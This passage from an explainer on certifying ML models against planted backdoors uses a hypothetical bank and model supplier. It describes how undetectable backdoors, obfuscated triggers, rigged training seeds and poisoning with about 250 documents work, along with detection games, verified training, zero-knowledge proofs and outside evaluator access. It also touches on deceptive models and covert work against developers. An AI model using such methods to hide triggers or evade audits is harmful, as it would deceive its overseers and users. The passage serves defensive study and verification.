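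For any x, r and x + r are each uniformly random on their own. If h errs on 1% of all strings, each of the two answers is wrong with probability 1%, so their difference is wrong with probability at most 2%. The bank repeats this with 15 independent choices of r and takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least eight runs are wrong, which happens with probability at most 1.5 × 10^(−10), or about one in seven billion.

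This bound holds for every x, including those that Snoogle made with the backdoor key. Adding r scrambles the signature in a triggered input before it reaches the model. Snoogle could place the model's errors wherever it liked, but only before the bank drew r. However, the bank must run the model on its own computers, because if Snoogle's server answered both queries, it could add them together to recover x and then coordinate its answers.

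With this defence, sampling can certify much more than the test claim. A model that errs on more than 1% of random strings has less than a one-in-10-billion chance of passing 2,292 tests on such strings. Once a model has passed, the bank can apply the bound of one in seven billion to every input, and therefore to every deployment distribution, whatever share of applications comes from Snoogle's customers. The bank has certified the model together with the procedure around it, and the model on its own may still have a backdoor.

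With enough correctly labelled strings, the bank could work out f by solving linear equations and would not need Snoogle. The defence is more valuable when some labels are wrong at random. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can then learn f from labelled examples, but someone who can query a mostly correct model can learn it easily.

The defence requires a task in which the answers to random inputs determine the answer to any given input. Computing the parity of a few bits is such a task, but deciding a loan application is not a parity computation, and few practical tasks are known to have the required structure.

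### How far the method extends

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for several richer kinds of task. They require the defended system to behave essentially the same whichever model the bank started with, as long as that model's average error was low. The trainer may choose the model and the input to attack, but not the true function or the distribution of ordinary inputs.

One result covers predictions that are linear in n real numbers, when ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. The method for bits fails here because a shifted input may fall outside the region, where nothing is known about the model's accuracy. The bank instead draws two random points on a line through x, each evenly distributed over the region. It runs the model on both points and extends the straight line through the two answers to get a prediction at x. Repeating this and taking the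 median removes the effect of occasional wildly wrong answers.

Extending the line magnifies small errors. In a region with many dimensions, random points are usually far from x. For example, a random point in a 100-dimensional ball lies within half a radius of the centre with probability 2^(−100). To get within δ of the right answer on every input, the bank needs a model that is within δ/(20n) on nearly all ordinary inputs. For n = 100, the model must be 2,000 times as accurate as the bank's final answers. In return, the number of queries does not depend on n and the bank needs no labelled examples, whereas learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

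Snoogle can still choose where the answer falls within the margin of δ, which could decide a borderline application. If the errors in the true labels are random and not malicious, the bank can use some labelled examples to estimate the bias that Snoogle introduced and subtract it, leaving no systematic error in the answers. This method also reduces the magnification from about n to about n^(9/10), or from 100 to 63 for n = 100, ignoring constants.

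For a polynomial of degree k, the bank queries k + 1 points on a line and fits a polynomial through the answers. The magnification grows to roughly (nk²)^k, where n is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs and degree 2, this is already 160,000, again ignoring constants, so few real models would be accurate enough.

Another method produces a clean classifier instead of correcting one answer at a time. It applies to functions of n bits, each written as +1 or −1, when all bit strings are equally common. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities. Suppose every parity that appears in the true function has a weight of at least τ in absolute value. If the model's average squared error is at most (τ/6)², each of its weights is within τ/3 of the true one. Parities in the true function therefore have weights of at least 2τ/3 in absolute value in the model, while all others have at most τ/3. A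 standard algorithm finds the parities with large weights by querying the model. The bank then discards the model's weights for these parities and estimates new ones from its own labelled examples, so the new classifier contains nothing that Snoogle chose.

This covers decision trees that classify an input with at most log₂ n yes-or-no questions. No one knows an efficient way to learn such trees from random examples, but this method is efficient if the bank has an accurate model to query. For trees with n = 1,024 input bits, and so at most ten questions, the theorem applies only if the model errs on no more than about one input in 38 million. Confirming that by sampling would take more than 100 million tests without an error.

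No method of this kind can work for every task. If the correct answers had no pattern at all, the model's answers on other inputs would give no information about the correct answer for x. The bank would have to run the model on x itself, which contains the trigger. The bank could always ignore the model and train its own, so a defence is only useful if it takes less work than that.

### Catching a triggered input as it arrives

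A bank that has the code of the signature backdoor cannot produce a triggered application, but it can easily recognise one by checking the signature. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when a defender can recognise triggered inputs in general. They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D and an original function f from a known class of functions that answer 0 or 1.
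2. Chance picks an input x* from D to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x* but agree with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must decide which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can sample inputs from D with the function's labels. In the bank's case, the game resembles Snoogle altering a model to misjudge one randomly chosen applicant. The game does not cover the signature service, whose triggered inputs practically never occur among ordinary applications.

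The trigger has to be random because the attacker could otherwise swap the roles of the two functions. Take the class of functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew x* from the start could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, the input it had to judge would be unrelated to the one where the function outputs 1, so it could only guess.

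For a defender with unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number v of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane into two sides have a VC dimension of 3, for example, because they can separate three points in all eight ways but cannot do the same for any four points. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of winning is

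max(1/2, 1 − Θ(v·ε))

where Θ hides constant factors. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/v. If ε is about 1/v, the attacker can use v inputs that the class can label in every way, and change the label of x* alone. Every labelling is equally plausible, so nothing about the result looks odd.

The defender's winning strategy is to train new functions on labels from the function received. Each training set has about 1/(5ε) examples, so at least four times out of five it contains no input whose label the attacker altered. The defender uses each new function to predict the label of the suspicious input, and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the label the received function gave it. This strategy provably fails with probability at most about 15·v·ε, which is 0.15% when v is 100 and ε is one in a million.

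The general version of this strategy takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so efficiently learnable classes are also efficiently defendable. The converse is false, at least when programs can consult a shared table of random bits. In that setting, a class of random functions cannot be learned efficiently, but it can be defended because any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so an attacker cannot find an f* close enough to f.

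Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker's original function uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input. To build the backdoored function, the attacker uses a reduced key that gives the correct bit on every input except x* and reveals nothing about the bit at x*. The attacker then adds the wrong bit for x* and obfuscates the program. The defender knows which input to check, but cannot tell that the program treats it differently or that the bit is wrong. Neural networks can compute any such circuit, so no efficient defence works for all neural networks.

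Some classes have a much faster defence than learning. In a decision tree, each yes-or-no question about a random bit string halves the share of inputs that remain. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 end points and a backdoor may affect at most a fraction 2^(−60) of inputs. If the original and backdoored trees disagree on x*, its paths through the two trees must together contain at least 60 questions, because otherwise the trees would disagree on a larger share of inputs than allowed. At least one of the paths must therefore contain 30 or more. In the original tree, less than one random input in a million follows a path that long. The defender can reject any input whose path contains 30 or more questions, which takes no more computation than using the tree.

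Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the model reaches its answer. They hope such defences could also detect the kind of deceptive models that concern Hubinger. Retraining on the model's answers is less promising there, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive behaviour. The game is an imperfect model of this problem, because a deceptive model's trigger need not be random. Mechanistic defences can also fail. Thomas Read found a logic formula with a backdoor on one input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula regularly receives every combination of values, so checking single gates for unusual combinations does not reveal the trigger.

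### Answering correctly or raising an alarm

A defender may answer a malicious input correctly without recognising it, or recognise it without being able to answer it correctly. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) count either as a success in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* In their model, an attacker sends a batch of questions, and the defender answers each one and flags those that look suspicious. The defence works if most answers are right, or if the defender's flagging rate is noticeably different from its rate on an ordinary batch.

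They prove that for every classification task learnable with modest resources, and a computing budget S, there is either one attack of about size S that beats every defender with much less than √S, or a published model that withstands every attacker with much less than √S. If S is 10^12 operations, √S is a million. An earlier framework by Gluch and other coauthors, in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), required a third possibility, a watermark that lets a trainer prove ownership of a model.

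The guarantees are weak in absolute terms. In one setting, either the attack causes errors on at least 10% of questions while shifting the flag rate by at most one percentage point, or a defence keeps errors to at most 25% unless the flag rate shifts by at least 0.005 percentage points. Detecting a shift that small could take hundreds of millions of questions.

For generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers, this division no longer holds when the gap in resources is slightly smaller. Under several strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a task for which no published model is safe, but a defender can be safe by doing extra work after seeing the questions. In one version, a defender who trains on about K examples and draws about √K more once the questions arrive withstands attackers who have about K examples. But any fixed model trained on about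 K examples loses to an attacker with only slightly more than √K.

The result supports experiments in which reasoning models became harder to attack when they spent more computation on each question. It does not show that extra computation would protect the bank from a backdoor in Snoogle's model, because the defender in these theorems trains its own model honestly and the attacker controls only the questions.

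## Which guarantees about training would make certification possible?

The bank can exclude the backdoors described so far if it knows that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm using clean data, clean code and random numbers it could not influence. Weaker guarantees leave some of these backdoors possible.

The table covers the six backdoors with a proof or proof sketch of undetectability: the signature, cosine, ReLU and collision backdoors, the one inside an obfuscated network, and the one that hides a sparse direction under added noise. The obfuscated backdoor survives only where honest suppliers also obfuscate their models, and the noise backdoor only where they also add noise. Each row includes the guarantees of the rows above it. In the rows above verified training, the bank does not rerun the training, because it hired Snoogle to avoid that work.

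| What the bank has | Constructions that survive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | All six | Outputs give a tester less to work with than the weights do. |
| Weights | All except the signature backdoor | The signature circuit is visible, although its trigger stays hidden. |
| Weights and data | The same five | None of the five changes the training data. |
| Training randomness revealed | The same five | Rigged random numbers look like honest ones. |
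| Randomness chosen by the bank or jointly | Obfuscated and noise backdoors | The bank can compare the random layer with the agreed numbers, but Snoogle can still alter the model after training. |
| Verified training | None of the six | Any departure from the agreed algorithm makes the proof fail. Poisoned data can still plant ordinary backdoors. |
| Controlled data and code | None of the six, and no poisoned data | Failures that nobody planted remain. |

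Verified training stops the obfuscated backdoor because Snoogle cannot prove that the backdoored program came from an honest run. Obfuscation preserves what a program computes, so an honest run never adds a trigger that the original network lacked.

### Why a correct computation can hide a backdoor

Suppose Snoogle proves to the bank that some random numbers would make the agreed algorithm, run on the agreed data, output this model. A cosine network's random numbers are its hidden weights, and a normal distribution can in principle produce any list of weights, so the statement is true of every backdoored cosine network.

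The same problem affects the collision backdoor. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, a backdoored run uses the same data and weight updates as an honest one and differs only in how the trainer generates the random numbers for the first layer.

The bank needs to know where r came from, which it cannot reliably determine from the finished computation or from statistical tests on r.

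### Who draws the random numbers?

Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the verifier supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it sampled them correctly, or several servers generate them together.

In the simplest arrangement, the bank sends Snoogle a random seed of, say, 256 bits, and a public generator expands it into all the random numbers used in training. For Collins and colleagues' cosine network, the bank would regenerate 76,800 hidden weights and compare them with the delivered ones, which takes well under a second. Snoogle must commit to the data and the code before it learns the seed, so that it can't adapt them to the seed. The generator must also have no unexplained constants like those in Dual EC DRBG.

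An honest seed does not remove the collisions that honest networks have anyway, but Snoogle would have to search for them like anyone else.

This arrangement protects the bank from Snoogle, but the bank could still plant a backdoor of its own if it chose the weights directly. A regulator who examined the model later would then face the same problem that the bank faced with Snoogle.

Alternatively, Snoogle can show that it had no freedom to rig the numbers. It could announce in advance that the seed will be a hash of next week's lottery results, and anyone could then check the hidden weights. If the generator behaves like a random function, the cosine backdoor would be impractical even with a seed that Snoogle picked freely. At the tolerance in the main experiment by Collins and colleagues, a random weight vector fits a given key with a probability of about one in five. All 1,200 vectors fit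 with a probability of about 10^(−839), so trying many seeds to find one that works is hopeless.

A dishonest trainer can still benefit from choosing the seed freely, because networks trained from different seeds often disagree about borderline cases. Snoogle could honestly train a hundred networks, each from a different seed, and deliver one that approves a friend's application.

### Tossing coins with someone you do not trust

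If the bank and Snoogle distrust each other, each can contribute a string of bits. They then combine the strings position by position, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. If either string is random and independent of the other, the result is random too. But they cannot simply exchange strings, because whoever sends second can choose the result. For example, if the bank sends 0110 first and Snoogle wants the result to be 1010, Snoogle can reply with 1100.

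Manuel Blum published a solution in 1981. A common form of his protocol produces one random bit as follows, with tiny numbers as an illustration:

1. Snoogle picks two large primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends the bank their product n. Here the primes are 3 and 7, so n = 21.
2. The bank picks a secret number x that has no factor in common with n, and sends the remainder of x² after division by n. With x = 2, it sends 4.
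3. Snoogle guesses the Jacobi symbol of x, a label of +1 or −1 that anyone who has x and n can compute quickly.
4. The bank reveals x. The random bit is 1 if Snoogle guessed correctly and 0 if not.
5. Snoogle reveals the primes, so that the bank can check that n had the right form.

Four numbers below 21 have squares that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 21. Two of them, 2 and 19, have the label −1, and the other two, 5 and 16, have the label +1. Snoogle knows the primes, so it can find all four, but it can't tell which one the bank picked. Its guess at the label is therefore right exactly half the time.

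The bank cannot switch labels after hearing the guess, because it would have to know 5 or 16 as well as 2. The difference between 5 and 2 is 3, which is a factor of 21. In general, anyone who knows a root from each pair can factor n, and there is no known efficient way to factor a product of large primes.

Repeating the protocol 256 times gives a seed. A quicker version generates the whole seed at once. The bank picks its string, adds random padding, and sends Snoogle a cryptographic hash of the two. The hash reveals nothing useful about the string but prevents the bank from changing it later. Snoogle then sends its own string, and the bank reveals its string and the padding.

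The same method works with many servers. Each server first sends a hash of its string, then reveals the string once all the hashes are in. The combined string is random as long as at least one server is honest and every server finishes. A dishonest server that waits until last can calculate the result and then claim to have crashed, so the rules must specify in advance what happens if a server drops out.

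The seed has to determine every random choice in training, including the order of the examples. In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by choosing the order in which a network sees unaltered training data.

### Checking a computation without repeating it

Once the seed, the data and the algorithm are fixed, training has one correct result. The bank could check Snoogle's result by repeating the training. An interactive proof would take the bank much less work, because it would only ask Snoogle random questions. If the result were wrong, Snoogle would almost certainly fail to answer them correctly.

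Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum based their proofs for delegated computation on a procedure called sum-check. Training consists largely of matrix products, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum. Suppose Snoogle claims that the values of

g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3

add up to 16 when x and y each run over 0 and 1. The bank could add the four values itself, but it proceeds as follows:

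1. Snoogle adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 4x + 6. The bank checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 6 and 10, add up to 16.
2. The bank picks a random value for x, say 5. The formula 4x + 6 gives 26, so Snoogle now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 26.
3. Snoogle sends g(5, y), which is 10y + 8. The bank checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 18, add up to 26.
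4. The bank picks a random value for y, say 7. The formula 10y + 8 gives 78, and the bank computes g(5, 7) for itself and also gets 78.

If Snoogle had claimed a sum of 17, it would have had to send a false formula in step 1 to pass the first check. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at the bank's random x. Snoogle would then have to lie again in step 3 to support that value, and the bank would catch the lie when it computed g itself. In practice the bank draws its random values from a set of at least billions of billions of numbers. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the bank needs only 30 short rounds and one evaluation of g.

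Verification is therefore fast, but proving is slow. Goldwasser and colleagues note that Snoogle would do considerably more work than training alone requires.

### What proofs of training cost

Many companies want to keep their weights and training data private. A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that a model came from a public algorithm without revealing the weights or the data. It does not hide the algorithm, which is often a trade secret, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out. Most early systems handled only simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and is often used for data in tables, such as loan applications.

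Deep networks are much harder, because a proof has to cover the forward pass, the gradient calculation and the weight update at every training step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that a 2024 system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove a single step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, a run of 10,000 steps would take more than three months to prove. They also cite a system for proving that training protected the privacy of its data, which can take around 100 hours on CIFAR-10's small images. They consider proving every step impractical for a large language model with current techniques.

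Liang and colleagues therefore prove something weaker, in four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word, and a range of acceptable results.
2. The trainer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The trainer proves what result the committed weights achieve on those texts.

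The trainer cannot tune the model to the test, because it commits to the weights before it sees the texts. Producing a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor checks the proof in less than half a second. These times are for texts of 512 tokens and include only the main operations of the network.

This method tests the network by sampling and guarantees that the tested weights are the committed ones. It proves nothing about how the network was trained, and a network with a signature check would pass if the auditor had approved an architecture that could contain one. The proof applies to a copy of the weights that the trainer has rounded to whole numbers. Szász and colleagues showed that a network can behave well in one kind of arithmetic and badly in another, so a bank that relied on such a proof should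 run the rounded copy.

### Repeating the training and comparing

A second party with enough computing power can check the training by running it again. Liang and colleagues call this approach optimistic because it relies on an independent auditor who can repeat the run and object if the result differs.

Suppose training takes 10,000 steps and Snoogle publishes a hash of the weights after each one. If the auditor's final weights differ from Snoogle's, they compare hashes at the halfway point. If those hashes agree, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. By continuing to halve the range, they find the first step on which they disagree after at most 14 comparisons. A judge can then settle the dispute by rerunning that one step.

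Replaying a random sample of steps saves the auditor work, but it reliably catches only a trainer who tampered with many steps. If Snoogle tampered with 500 of the 10,000 steps, replaying 100 of them has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one bad step. But a backdoor might need only one altered step, which the same sample would have a 1% chance of finding. Sampling does not help with the cosine backdoor either, because every step of its training is correct. The auditor has to regenerate the starting weights from the agreed seed, which is the part of the run that takes the least computation to repeat.

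Honest runs also differ, because rounding errors vary between graphics processors and grow over thousands of steps. An auditor who tolerates these differences allows Snoogle to hide small malicious changes among them. For example, planting a collision key in a first layer with 10,000 inputs changes a typical weight by only about 0.01.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the discrepancies instead of tolerating them. The trainer computes with extra digits and then rounds each intermediate result, so two processors that disagree only in the last digits usually get the same number. When a result is so close to a rounding boundary that the processors might round it differently, the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. Srivastava et al. used this method to reproduce training runs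 exactly on three types of Nvidia processor, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

The auditor still has to do about as much work as the trainer. A bank that hired Snoogle for its computing power would need another company with enough computing power to do the audit, and would have to trust that company not to collude with Snoogle.

### Certifying accuracy close to the best possible

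A bank may care less about how Snoogle trained the model than about whether the model is as good as it could be. If the model misclassifies 8% of held-out applications, the bank cannot tell from the test whether a better supplier would have reached 5%.

In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff study this problem under the name PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning. The parties agree on a class of classifiers. Let OPT be the lowest failure rate that any classifier in the class achieves on the distribution D. The bank has some labelled examples from D and exchanges messages with Snoogle. A protocol has to meet two conditions:

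- If Snoogle is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bank ends up with a classifier whose failure rate on D is at most OPT + ε.
- Whatever Snoogle does, the bank accepts a classifier with a higher failure rate than that with probability at most δ.

Such a protocol is useful if it takes the bank less effort than learning the classifier without help. The 2021 paper gives a class for which learning takes about d examples but verification takes only about √d, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With d = 10,000, that is about 10,000 examples for learning and about 100 for verification. For functions that are sums of a few parities, Snoogle needs to query the true function on inputs of its choice, while the bank can check the result using only random examples. The paper also describes a class for which verification takes almost as many examples as learning.

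PAC verification does not rule out triggers, because both of its conditions concern an average over D, and the signature backdoor leaves that average practically unchanged. The agreed class can provide some protection. Linear classifiers, for example, cannot implement a signature check, but a class that contains all networks of a certain size may well include some that can.

### What perfect verification leaves open

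Even if Snoogle proves that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data with an honestly chosen seed, the data may be poisoned, possibly by someone else. Large language models learn from text collected from the web, where anyone can publish.

Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker therefore does not need to control a fixed percentage of the data.

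Reading a random sample of the data is a poor defence against so few poisoned documents. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest data set contains 260 million documents, and about one in a million is poisoned. By the formula for clean runs, an auditor would need to read about three million documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

None of the six constructions in the table works by poisoning alone, so verified training with an honest seed would confine a malicious data supplier to backdoors that a network can learn from examples. These backdoors are easier to find by other means. Scanners have recovered many of them from finished language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues take the success of spectral detectors as a sign that poisoning is unlikely to produce an undetectable backdoor.

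Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verification handles only a provider who contributes computing power. They consider the problem considerably harder when the provider also contributes expertise, for example by designing the algorithm, and leave it for future work. Suppose Snoogle recommends an architecture whose first layer contains fixed weights "that work well in practice". The bank adopts it, and Snoogle proves that it trained the network exactly as specified. If the fixed weights contain a cosine key, the proof is still correct, because the backdoor is part of the specification. The bank could protect itself by accepting only constants that can be derived from a public rule, but it would need enough expertise to notice the constants and to judge the rest of the design.

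The compiler, the program that prepares the finished weights to run on a particular computer, can also plant a trigger. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated a malicious compiler that inserts a backdoor after training, so neither the data nor the trained weights show any sign of it. If the bank uses the model through Snoogle's servers, it also has to trust that Snoogle is running the model it certified. Zero-knowledge proofs can help by showing that a committed model gave a particular answer, which takes far less computation than proving how it was trained. *ZKTorch* (2025) produces such proofs for every model in a standard set of benchmarks for small devices, and for LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. But such a proof would be equally valid if a trigger produced the answer.

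Honestly trained models still have rare errors and adversarial examples, and a proof that training was honest does not remove them. But if nobody holds a backdoor key, the bank can again treat a long search without a failure as some evidence about what users will find.

### What outside evaluators could see in late 2026

The developers of the largest language models are in Snoogle's position, since outsiders cannot repeat their training runs. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they could then observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

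Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

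Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that staff may share anything outside those categories with METR, as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. METR could in principle ask for training data, logs and random seeds. But white-box access includes the architecture, which anyone would need to rerun the training.

Another limit, shown by the first published results, is that readers have to trust the evaluators' judgement about evidence they cannot see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal figures on training and computing power and let it interview staff. METR was assessing how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so it did not look for backdoors. It could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found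 most informative, to keep it from other developers. Zero-knowledge proofs are meant to avoid this kind of trust in evaluators, but they do not yet work for training at this scale.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, promises access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the list, which includes model checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation.

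The agreements are narrower than the list suggests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the terms for each organisation. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers. It will see selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It can sample outputs from relevant checkpoints, which is black-box access, and read records of the model's behaviour during training. Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse the models' inner workings.

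Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. Many AI safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, though talks with Anthropic soon moved on. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports.

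OpenAI's assessors can therefore see training data and some training records, chosen to suit each assessment. The list does not include random seeds, and none of the four assessments, as described, involves repeating or proving a training run. An evaluator would learn little about a frontier model from seeds alone, because the known backdoors that tamper only with randomness need a random layer that training leaves unchanged. An evaluator who also had the data, code and architecture could check a run by repeating it, but would need about as much computing power as the developer used.
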